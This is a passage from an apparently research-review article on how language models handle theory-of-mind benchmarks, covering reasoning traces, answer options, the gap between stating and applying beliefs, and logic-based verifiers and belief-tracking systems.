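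This would also explain several of the other results. Greater effort makes o3 think longer, and OpenAI's output limits normally count hidden reasoning, so more of its responses would be cut off. Fourth-order questions would be affected most because they need the most steps. Qwen3-32B's best thinking limit on Hi-ToM, 2,000 tokens, is just below the maximum. The difference between the two ways of stopping Qwen3-8B is also consistent with this. A fixed limit of 1,500 tokens, which guarantees room for an answer, gained 22.5 points, compared with 7.6 for the "wait" rule, which can leave no room because a model can keep thinking without using the word.

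Other results are harder to explain this way. The reasoning model scores lower in all five pairs on ToMATO, where R1's errors are much less concentrated in long responses. Qwen3-32B does better on Hi-ToM with thinking on than off. Some wrong traces also contain identifiable mistakes about who believes what, so at least part of the failure is in tracking beliefs.

Cut-off traces could account for most of the effect or very little of it, and the published results are not detailed enough to tell. The paper's appendix plots response lengths by model and benchmark, but it does not report how many responses hit the limit or ended without an answer, or which models had a limit that could not be adjusted. Counting the unanswered responses, or repeating the test with a much higher limit, would show how much of the effect comes from cut-off traces.

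The answer also matters for faithfulness, because a forced stop is a version of the truncation test that Lanham and colleagues used. If Qwen3-8B had a correct answer at 1,500 tokens and later changed it to a wrong one, its final answer depended on the later part of the trace. If the trace reached the token limit before it finished, the forced stop shows only that the model could already answer by that point.

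### Working backwards from the options

Gong and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often searched Hi-ToM's 15 answer options for one they could justify, instead of following the story. They call this "option matching". When they removed the options and had the models name the location themselves, R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with thinking off.

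The paper prints reasoning traces for one question with and without answer options. The trace jumps between candidate answers when the options are present, but goes through the events in order when they are absent.

A model that searches the list may do worse because it picks a plausible wrong answer, or because it writes more when there are fifteen candidates to consider and reaches its output limit. The published results do not separate these two effects either.

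Gong and colleagues hid the answer options while the model reasoned and showed them only when it had to choose, so that the options would not influence the reasoning. This improved accuracy on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, whose questions are more open-ended. Hiding the options does not always stop a model from reasoning towards a list of them. In one ToMBench example, where the question is why a manager nods to an employee, the model writes that the options are missing and makes up four of its own.

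Option matching is a poor way to work out a belief, but it need not make a trace unfaithful. A trace in which the model explicitly considers the containers one by one may accurately describe how it chose. A trace would be misleading if the model picked an option first and then wrote an orderly account of who saw what. Removing the options from the prompt shows that they affect accuracy, but not whether the model acknowledges their influence in its trace.

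### Mistakes that readers found

Gong and colleagues read traces that led to wrong answers and sorted the mistakes into five types. Two are specifically about following beliefs.

A *state-tracking error* is a mistake about the order of events or who saw them. In the paper's example, the trace bases Owen's belief on the object's last move, even though he left before it. A *perspective error* is a report of the wrong person's belief, for example by treating what one character saw as what another thinks.

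In the other three, the model relies on something not in the story, treats a character's claim as a fact everyone now knows, or forces events into a familiar script, such as reading an ordinary exchange as a negotiation.

The categories can overlap. For example, a trace of the milk story could contain "the milk is in the pantry, so Sally will look in the pantry" whether the model lost track of Sally's departure or kept track of it and still attributed its own information to her.

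The paper gives no counts for the five types, so it does not show which is most common. The readers also looked only at traces with wrong answers. A trace can contain a state-tracking error and still end correctly, as with the 3-billion-parameter model that overlooked a pumpkin being moved. If such errors are nearly as common before right answers, they explain little about the wrong ones. Scoring all traces against a gold belief annotation would show how often the errors precede right and wrong answers.

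### Evidence that thinking helps

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion using a much smaller set of questions. It tested Claude, GPT-5, R1 and Grok-3-mini as reasoning models, and also tested Claude with its thinking mode off. An answer earned full marks only if the reasoning was also right, and half marks if the reasoning was close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain its answer.

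Standard Sally-Anne stories were too easy to distinguish most of the models. All got full marks except Grok-3-mini, which scored 0.67 on the second-order version. On longer stories with beliefs nested up to five deep, Claude answered 100% of the questions correctly with thinking on and 92% with it off.

The clearest differences came from new stories based on Ullman's alterations. The scores below are averages over two questions per story, on a scale from 0 to 1.

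| What is different | Claude, thinking | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled box is see-through | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The character cannot read the sign | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A trusted friend says what is in the box | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| The character filled and labelled the box | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The flower is in see-through containers | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
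| The flower is on the furniture, not in it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other person phones about the move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Only the two Claude columns compare the same model with and without thinking, and each covers 14 questions. With thinking, Claude went from half marks to full marks on several stories, but it still failed both stories that it had failed completely without thinking.

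The trace in which Claude describes the problem as "a classic false belief task" comes from one of those two. Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. When Adu returns, he should see the flower right away, but Claude concludes that he will look on the chest. The paper rejects the idea that the model is matching the story to a familiar pattern, because that would not explain the improvement on other tasks. However, that improvement does not rule out pattern matching on this story.

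Even so, naming the pattern in the trace probably didn't cause the mistake, because Claude also failed both questions with thinking off. The phrase may accurately describe a habit the model has in either mode, or it may be a stock phrase the model writes for any story with this structure. One way to find out would be to delete the phrase and let the model continue.

The paper also reproduces benchmark results from Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), which complicate the question of how reasoning effort affects accuracy. On a reworded version of ToMi, o3-mini's average accuracy stayed at about 64% at every effort setting, even though the results behind that average shifted a lot.

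| Model and effort | False-belief questions (%) | True-belief questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| o1, low | 98.5 | 37.0 |
| o1, medium | 96.0 | 45.5 |
| o1, high | 97.0 | 49.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini judged characters to be mistaken more often, whether or not they were. A benchmark with only false-belief questions would have shown a 37-point gain. More effort affected the larger o1 differently, improving its accuracy on true beliefs with little change on false ones.

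### Current models and questions without shortcuts

Many older belief tests are now too easy to be useful. In *CogToM*, average accuracy on most questions from established tasks is 90% to 100%. Hi-ToM still distinguishes between models, but its fourth-order questions seldom require four levels of reasoning.

You and colleagues explain why with a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched the last move together, that one event settles the whole chain. They therefore count how many different events a question depends on:

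effective order = number of distinct events that settle "Amy thinks", "Amy thinks Ben thinks", and so on to the full chain

Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and the average is 2.07. In 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter chain of beliefs or the object's real location. This may be why V3's accuracy hardly changes from first to fourth order. A model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, and working through every level gives it more chances to make a mistake or run out of tokens.

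HopToM, a new benchmark from You and colleagues, has questions from first to fifth order. Each question depends on as many events as its order, so a third-order question depends on three events. The models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The table gives average accuracy for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| How the models answered | Fourth order (%) | Fifth order (%) |
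|---|---|---|
| Directly | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| After a prompt to reason step by step | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| With thinking mode on | 60.5 | 57.9 |

The rows are not perfectly matched, since the direct answers cover both narratives and dialogues, while the prompted ones cover only narratives. Still, differences this large suggest thinking helps most on deep nesting, where R1 did worst. The questions are also hard for people. Twenty participants, who could not reread the stories, answered 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly.

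*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions after a step-by-step prompt: 85.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, 83.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 71.3% for GPT-5.4 and 58.8% for Gemma 4. GPT-5.4 did worse on second-order questions (60.0%), another sign that the order labels do not measure difficulty. Lei and colleagues varied reasoning effort only while guiding the models through each character's perspective. With that guidance, Gemini's overall accuracy was 97.3% at low effort and 98.5% at high effort, and GPT-5.4's was 100% at both. Directly repeating the o3 experiment on a current model without such guidance would be more informative.

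Answer options do not have a consistent effect on current models either. When You and colleagues added seven answer options to the HopToM narratives, with thinking off, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34.0% to 92.4% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34.2% to 44.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%, and GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed. Because thinking was off, errors in a long reasoning trace about the options cannot explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop.

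### What a reader can learn from a trace

Besides checking whether a trace is correct and agrees with the answer, a reader can sometimes use the order of the text to judge whether an explanation could have produced the answer. With thinking off, Claude said that Jake believed a box held shoes, though Jake had put toys in it and labelled it "nike shoes" himself. Claude then explained that the label would override Jake's memory. This explanation came after the answer, so it cannot have produced the answer. Asked why, Claude reversed itself and said that Jake would remember the toys. The January study relied on this sort of follow-up explanation for GPT-5, whose public interface filters out most of the reasoning. Such explanations are weaker evidence than a trace written before the answer.

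When a trace states a wrong belief and the answer matches it, reading the trace cannot rule out that both had the same cause. You et al. tested what answers depended on by blocking two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, from using one paragraph of the story at a time. The models answered directly, without writing a trace. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter chain, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. Across all orders, the paragraph that settled the shorter chain had the largest effect on these wrong answers in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen. Blocking the paragraph that settled the full question made almost no difference. This method identifies the evidence behind a perspective error, which a trace can only suggest. The same test on a model that has written a trace could check whether its answer depends on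 the events the trace cites.

Stating a belief before acting can also improve a model's behaviour even when the belief is wrong. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a repeated game against a program that anticipates its opponent's expectations. Telling DeepSeek's chat model to predict the program's next move before choosing its own raised its average payoff from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. The predictions alone gave no reason to expect these gains. Part of the benefit may have come from changing moves more often, since groups that switched more also tended to earn more.

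## Models that state a belief correctly and then predict behaviour that contradicts it

Researchers have found that models can correctly say what a character in an everyday story knows, then predict that she will act on information she doesn't have. Psychologists call the ability to identify what someone knows explicit theory of mind, and the ability to use a belief to predict or judge behaviour applied theory of mind. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence in *SimpleToM*, a test of 1,147 two-sentence stories that they later extended to models up to GPT-5.

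### Mary and the mouldy Pringles

In one story, some of the crisps in a can of Pringles are mouldy, and a shopper called Mary takes the can to the checkout. Each story has three questions, each with two possible answers.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? | No | Yes |
| Behaviour: what will Mary likely do next? | Pay for the crisps | Report the mould |
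| Judgment: Mary paid and did not report the mould. How would you describe that? | Reasonable | Not reasonable |

The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a correct answer can depend on an unstated fact, such as that nobody can see into a sealed can. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones and cheating in another room. Gu and colleagues used language models to generate 3,600 candidates and kept only those that three annotators all accepted on every point.

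They tested 21 models. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of them, with margins of error of at most three points.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
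| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Ten of the 21 models scored above 95% on questions about mental state, but seven of those ten scored at least 30 points lower on predicting behaviour. Reasoning models did better on average, but not consistently. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 25 points higher than the finished model on predicting behaviour, and setting o1 to high reasoning effort raised its score by less than two points.

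These averages also set a minimum for how often each model contradicted itself. GPT-5 was right about awareness in 98.5% of stories and about behaviour in 64.4%. Even if it was right about awareness in every story where it predicted behaviour correctly, that leaves 34.1% of stories, or about 391, where it said that the character didn't know something and then predicted that she would act as if she did. For o1-preview the minimum is 11.5%.

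Guessing would give 50% on judgment, so Llama-3.1-405B's score of 10% means it nearly always called the character's behaviour unreasonable. That would be correct if Mary knew about the mould. In stories where a seller hides the flaws of a healthcare product, models predicted behaviour unusually well. They predicted that an athlete who didn't know a recovery cream contained a banned substance would buy it, but then judged the purchase unreasonable.

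Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6% on judgment, better than most of the larger models, but apparently by chance. It got the behaviour wrong and the judgment right in 33% of stories, and the reverse in 17%. If its two answers were independent, its overall scores would produce rates of 34% and 17%.

Gu and colleagues also collected one human answer to each of 150 questions about 50 of the stories. People did well on all three types of question, and their scores dropped much less than the models' did. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the annotators had already removed stories if any of them doubted the predicted action, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of 30 points or more.

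### When the right answer is always "no"

Every SimpleToM story is about someone who lacks a piece of information, so the right answer to the mental-state question is always "no". A model that answered "no" without reading the story would score 100% on that question. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested, scored 91.8% on mental state, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 62.1%.

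Gu and colleagues deliberately used only false-belief stories, so a model could answer every belief question correctly by always saying "no". Stories in which Mary opens the can first would show whether it ever answers "yes". This concern isn't limited to small models. On the reworded ToMi stories, o1 answered fewer than half of the true-belief questions correctly at every effort setting, which suggests that it attributes ignorance too readily. To the extent that a model says "no" by default, it hasn't inferred a belief that it could apply, so the gap between its belief and behaviour scores overstates its failure to use what it has inferred.

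The judgment question has a different weakness, which is that it mentions an option Mary had no reason to consider. It states that she paid "and not" that she reported the mould. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three strong models, and accuracy never exceeded 30%. Some of these wordings asked whether the choice was wrong, making "no" the right answer, so a general preference for negative answers is an unlikely explanation for the low accuracy. However, the alternative wordings they print all still mention the option Mary didn't take.

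### The belief is in a different response

GPT-4o answers one question by stating that Mary is unaware of the mould and another by predicting that she will report it. The answers are in separate responses, and the second response doesn't include the first. This contradiction therefore differs from a failure of trace–answer agreement, which is a contradiction within one response.

In the basic test, most of the models wrote no reasoning trace, so the faithfulness of their reasoning couldn't be assessed. If a model does write a trace before predicting that Mary will report the mould, it might write that she doesn't know about the mould, which would contradict its prediction. It might also write that she does know, or not mention what she knows. The scores don't distinguish these cases.

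Gu and colleagues print one example with its reasoning trace. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards a community garden. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly answers that the neighbour doesn't know about the snake. When asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, it predicts that he will keep his distance and call animal control. In the trace, he acts "upon knowing or suspecting that the toolbox contains a venomous snake".

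This trace does attribute a mental state to the neighbour, and the answer follows from it, although Gu and colleagues present the trace as failing to consider his mental state. So the trace is incorrect but agrees with the answer, and it may well be faithful. A reader who saw only this response would have a reasonable explanation of the error.

The gap between what a model says a character believes and what it predicts the character will do bears only indirectly on faithfulness. It shows that a correct answer about a belief is poor evidence that the model will use that belief in its next prediction, so correct answers don't establish what the prediction relies on.

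### Reminding a model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap. The most informative was a reminder, which put the mental-state question and the model's own answer into the prompt, as if from earlier in the conversation, before asking about behaviour or judgment. They also tried a general instruction to think step by step, and a hint to think carefully about what each person is aware of. They gave the hint with and without an instruction to write a trace.

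Each cell gives accuracy in percent on behaviour, then judgment.

| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Step-by-step trace | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Awareness hint, no trace | 68.6 / 20.5 | 83.3 / 15.4 | 88.9 / 52.2 |
| Awareness hint and trace | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
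| Reminder | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Reminder, awareness hint and trace | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

In these results, the reminder is the closest thing to an intervention on a stated belief, because it adds a specific belief to the prompt and many answers change. If a model's predictions always followed the inserted answer, it would score about the same on behaviour as on mental state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close, with 96.9% on behaviour and 97.9% on mental state. GPT-4o scored 13 points lower on behaviour than on mental state. GPT-3.5 scored only 36.5% on mental state, so most of its reminders contained a wrong answer about awareness, but its behaviour score of 12.2% was lower than those errors alone would explain.

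A model doesn't necessarily use a belief for every question, even when the prompt states it. With the reminder, Llama-3.1-405B predicted behaviour correctly in 89.5% of stories but judged it correctly in 25.8%. In at least 63.7% of stories, it therefore predicted the character's action correctly but called the same action unreasonable, although the prompt stated her ignorance both times.

The reminder also changes two things at once. It supplies an answer, and it signals that awareness is relevant. Two further versions would separate these effects:

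- The prompt includes the mental-state question without an answer. If behaviour improves just as much, the signal was enough.
- The prompt includes the wrong answer, that Mary is aware of the mould. If the model uses the inserted belief, it should now predict that she will report it.

Gu and colleagues report neither. Even the second version would only test whether a model uses a belief that someone has put in its prompt. Showing that the model uses a belief it has written in its own trace requires editing the trace.

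Gu and colleagues gave the awareness hint in almost the same words with and without a trace, so their results also give some evidence about the effect of traces. On behaviour, the hint accounted for most of Llama-3.1-405B's improvement. With the hint, the model scored 83.3% without a trace and 87.5% with one. On judgment, its accuracy was 15.4% with only the hint, 35.2% with only a trace and 79.9% with both. GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. The models therefore seem to benefit from writing about awareness before they answer judgment questions. It is still unclear whether their answers follow from the particular beliefs they write, because nobody changed those beliefs to see whether the answers changed too.

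In one example, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a colleague invites him to play beach volleyball, expecting an enthusiastic yes. The hint leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet to note that the story doesn't say whether the colleague knows about the bite, but Claude then calls the expectation unreasonable either way. With the reminder added, Claude starts from the premise that the colleague doesn't know and calls the expectation reasonable. The first verdict is arguably defensible, since an enthusiastic yes is a lot to expect of anyone, but the benchmark counts it as wrong.

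### Missing capacity or unused competence?

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß examined how much of the gap smaller models could close. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on mental state, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment. Its average of 51.5% is not close to any of the three scores. Reminding the model of its own mental-state answer raised its behaviour score to 63.2% and its judgment score to 34.0%.

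A model that states a belief correctly and then predicts behaviour that contradicts it may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action. Alternatively, it may have the relevant knowledge but not apply it consistently unless prompted to. Developers would need to improve the model's underlying abilities in the first case and find better ways to draw on its existing ones in the second.

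The jump from 28.9% to 63.2% shows that the ordinary test understates what the model can do. It seems to favour unused competence but doesn't establish it, because the reminder gives the model part of the solution and leaves a shorter inference than the original question required. The remaining errors don't establish a missing capacity either, because a different prompt might remove them. Saxena and colleagues accept both points in their main discussion, but they are less careful in their limitations section, where they describe applied theory of mind as often latent rather than absent.

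Another of their experiments counts against the simplest version of the idea that models understand a character's belief but fail to use it. Before each test question, they showed the model one solved behaviour question from the same family of scenarios. Llama's accuracy rose to 66.0% on behaviour but fell to 14.0% on judgment. If the example had prompted the model to take the character's ignorance into account, both should have improved. The example may instead have shown the model which kind of action to choose.

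Brief extra training on the solved example, combined with the reminder, brought accuracy at predicting behaviour to 69.7%. On another benchmark, where beliefs change over five scenes, accuracy stayed low even when the prompt supplied the correct mental states.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues had models answer with an option's letter, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option. The two studies have two models in common.

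| Model | How researchers read the answer | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Written letter | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | More probable option | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Written letter | 76.4 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | More probable option | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |

Qwen's judgment score differs by 50 points on the same stories. The prompts also differed, so the scoring method may not fully explain the difference. Still, if either hypothesis described a fixed property of the model, a difference this large would be hard to explain. Both studies find that these models recognise ignorance better than they predict behaviour, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much better.

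### Does GPT-4o link beliefs to actions in a stable way?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that a theory of mind should be a single model of how mental states cause behaviour, so passing tests of belief isn't enough to show that a system has one. They look for a model that combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically, works the same way in different settings, and makes predictions that fit its explanations.

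In their first setting, a character called Jason is in a room with a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what Jason likes, what he believes is in each container and what is really there, which gave 243 combinations, and asked GPT-4o which container he would open. Its answers matched a rule-based model of human reasoning better than they matched simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or distance. GPT-4o therefore did reasonably well on the first feature.

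The second setting has the same logical structure, but with film genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. The character is at a film festival and chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. If GPT-4o used one general model, its answers in the first setting should predict its answers in the second. The correlation was only 0.48 for predicted actions. When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

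A correlation of 0.48 may make GPT-4o's predictions seem less consistent than they are. In the first setting, the human-like model predicts the box 85% of the time. If GPT-4o chose the nearer option that often in both settings, two sets of yes-or-no predictions with this correlation would still agree in about 87% of cases, against 75% by chance. The walk and the wait may also not be equally demanding, so a person with a perfectly stable theory of mind might think that Jason would walk 50 steps for an apple but wouldn't wait 90 minutes for a romance. Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers that would show how consistent people's predictions are across the two settings.

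The researchers' third test is the closest to the SimpleToM gap. They showed GPT-4o what a character did and had it infer his beliefs or desires. They then checked whether GPT-4o would predict the action when given those same beliefs and desires. It often failed to do so in both settings. They conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences, but the result shows only that the two don't always match.

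Like most of the SimpleToM results, these come from separate queries without a written trace. The researchers ran them on only one model, in November 2024, but expect other models to behave similarly.

### Six ways of asking who knows

A model can also contradict itself without predicting any behaviour. In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) asked models about the same piece of knowledge in six ways. In one conversation, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever while Kailey is away getting coffee. The model has to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is, once in its own words and once by choosing an option. It also has to list who could answer a question about the breed, and say yes or no for each person. Finally, the model is told the breed and has to say who knows it, again as a list and person by person.

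All six question types depend on who was there when Linda spoke. If a model gets some right and others wrong, Kim and colleagues call its theory of mind "illusory". Their main score gives credit only when a model correctly answers every type for the same piece of information, except the free-form question, which they leave out so that they can compare models with people.

People got 28 of 32 sets entirely right, or 87.5%. GPT-4 got 26.6% with a step-by-step prompt in June 2023, and 14.8% in October. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran the test in 2026 on a sample of 174 sets. GPT-5.5 got 67.4%, and three other models scored above 60%. The models were still better at choosing between two stated beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something.

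An all-or-nothing score can make ordinary mistakes look like incoherence. A model that is right 92% of the time on each of five question types, with unrelated mistakes, will get all five right in about 66% of sets. People also had an easier task, because Kim and colleagues didn't ask them the yes-or-no questions. The difference between choosing and listing is better evidence that answers depend on the format, although listing everyone correctly also requires more separate judgements.

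Writing a trace didn't reliably make models more consistent. Kim and colleagues measured how often a model's answers about what a given character knew agreed with one another. With a step-by-step prompt, the rate rose from 66.8% to 73.4% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but fell from 51.6% to 44.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 43.3% to 24.3% for Llama 2. On the list questions, traces made models less likely to include people who didn't know the information, but made most models more likely to leave out people who did. Similarly, o3-mini became more likely to judge characters mistaken as it reasoned for longer.

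Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable readings of the conversation. In one set from the rerun, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in, says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. One model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The benchmark marks this as wrong, as it would if the model had missed Nina's late arrival, and readers can distinguish the two cases only by checking the model's reasoning.

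## When a correct record of beliefs is supplied or checked

A model may answer a belief question wrongly because it misread who saw what, or because it drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. An ordinary chain of thought mixes the two steps. Several systems separate them with an explicit record of what each character saw, heard or believes, which a program or a second model writes, checks or reads. These systems were mostly designed to improve accuracy, but the experiments also give some idea of how often a model's answer follows from a correct record.

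### Updating beliefs with logic

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for working out how events change what people believe. The logic represents beliefs with possible worlds, each a complete description of the facts. A character believes something if it is true in every world the character considers possible. An event can change the facts, and it can look different to different characters.

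In their example, John, Mary and Alice are in a kitchen. John puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and Mary then moves it to the table. Before the move, a single world is enough, in which the chocolate is in the drawer, and all three consider only that world possible. Two events can represent the move. One is the move itself, which Mary and Alice see, and the other is "nothing", which John, who is out of the room, believes happened.

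An operation called the product update then pairs each world with each event that could occur in it. It works out what each character considers possible by this rule:

a character in (*w*, *e*) considers (*v*, *f*) possible if, before the update, the character considered world *v* possible in world *w*, and considers event *f* possible when event *e* occurs

The update turns the single drawer world into two.

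| World after the update | Where the chocolate is | World that Mary and Alice consider possible | World that John considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer + move (actual) | table | Drawer + move | Drawer + nothing |
| Drawer + nothing | drawer | Drawer + nothing | Drawer + nothing |

In the actual world, Mary considers only the actual world possible, and John considers only the second world possible, where the chocolate is in the drawer. Mary therefore thinks that John thinks the chocolate is in the drawer. In the second world, Mary also considers only that world possible, so John wrongly thinks that she still believes the chocolate is in the drawer. The same two rows are enough to work out beliefs nested to any depth.

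### Scoring each step of a trace

Wu and colleagues used a program based on this logic to train a verifier, a model that judges the steps of another model's trace. They generated 20,000 questions with the Hi-ToM script and had GPT-4o-mini write a trace for each, which produced a mixture of good and bad reasoning. The program computed the correct belief after every sentence, so it could label each step right or wrong without human help. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict the labels. If *y* is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and *f* is the verifier's score between 0 and 1, the standard penalty for each step is

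penalty = −[*y* log *f* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*)]

A score of 0.9 costs the verifier 0.11 if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong.

At test time, a smaller model writes up to 1,024 traces for the same question, and the verifier scores every step. There are four ways to combine the step scores into one score for the trace, and they can give different results, as two invented traces of the chocolate story show.

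| Answer | Step scores | Last | Lowest | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| table | 0.9, 0.3, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.26 |

Judging by the last step alone would favour the second trace, despite its bad middle step. For their main results, Wu and colleagues summed the scores of all traces that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. The table gives percentage accuracy on Hi-ToM questions.

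| Model | All orders: one trace | With verifier | Fourth order: one trace | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1 | 60.9 | 29.2 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4 | 81.0 | 36.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3 | 60.0 | 34.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5 | 64.5 | 47.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1 | 84.5 | 46.0 | 65.0 |

Taking the most common answer among the traces did not improve accuracy, so the extra samples alone don't explain the gains. But the test was small, with 40 questions per order for most models and only 12 or 13 for Llama-3.2-1B, judging by the scores. Wu and colleagues also report results from the best of the four scoring methods, which inflates the results unless they chose the method in advance.

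In a second procedure, the verifier scored each new step as the model wrote it, and only the highest-scoring partial traces continued. This raised Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy from 60.4% to 87.0%, but lowered its accuracy on questions about where the object really was from 96.5% to 80.0%. On Kosinski's hand-written stories, which the verifier had not been trained on, choosing among complete traces raised the accuracy of the two largest Qwen models by 4 to 5 points.

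Wu and colleagues want the model's reasoning to be "justified" in the sense of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They argue that a right answer alone is not enough to tell sound reasoning from a guess. But the verifier checks the written steps, which might not be the process that produced the answer.

The results do rule out one alternative explanation for the link that Nickel and colleagues found between correct traces and correct answers. The verifier chooses among traces of the same story, so differences in difficulty between stories can't explain why the traces it prefers have better answers. A misreading that affects both the trace and the answer in one attempt could still explain it. The verifier may also be judging little more than the answer, because each step in the required format restates the belief that the question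 asks about. But scoring a trace by its lowest step score or by the product of its step scores was more reliable under the weighted vote than scoring it by its last step, so earlier mistakes do seem to help predict a wrong answer.

### Turning a story into checked states

PDDL-MIND, the system in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, gives the model a record of beliefs instead of checking one the model wrote. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation from automated planning in which every action has preconditions and effects. To open a microwave, for example, a character must be in the same place as the microwave. Afterwards, the microwave is open and the character has seen what is inside.

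The researchers wrote one set of such rules for all their tests. The system then works in four steps.

1. A language model translates the setting into a list of facts, such as where each character is.
2. The model translates the events of the story into a list of actions.
3. A program checks each action in turn. If its preconditions hold, the program updates the facts, and otherwise it ignores the action.
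4. The model receives the resulting sequence of states along with the question, and reasons step by step to an answer.

After each action, the record lists the objects the character has seen so far and any remarks the character has heard. It doesn't list the character's beliefs or goals, which the model still has to infer.

The main tests used MMToM-QA, which is about a person searching a home, and MuMa-ToM, which is about several people acting and talking. Both include questions about goals as well as beliefs. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent.

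| What GPT-4o received | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story and a step-by-step prompt | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| The list of actions, without checked states | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| The checked states | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| People, for comparison | 82.5 | 93.5 |

Much of the gain came from turning the story into a list of actions, and checked states added another 9 to 11 points. When GPT-4o also had to write the rules, it did slightly worse than with the list of actions alone. On FANToM's conversations, the full system raised the average from 45.3% to 78.5%. The paper concludes that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because of poor record-keeping, not poor reasoning about beliefs. It also acknowledges that some of the gain may come from rules that suit these particular benchmarks.

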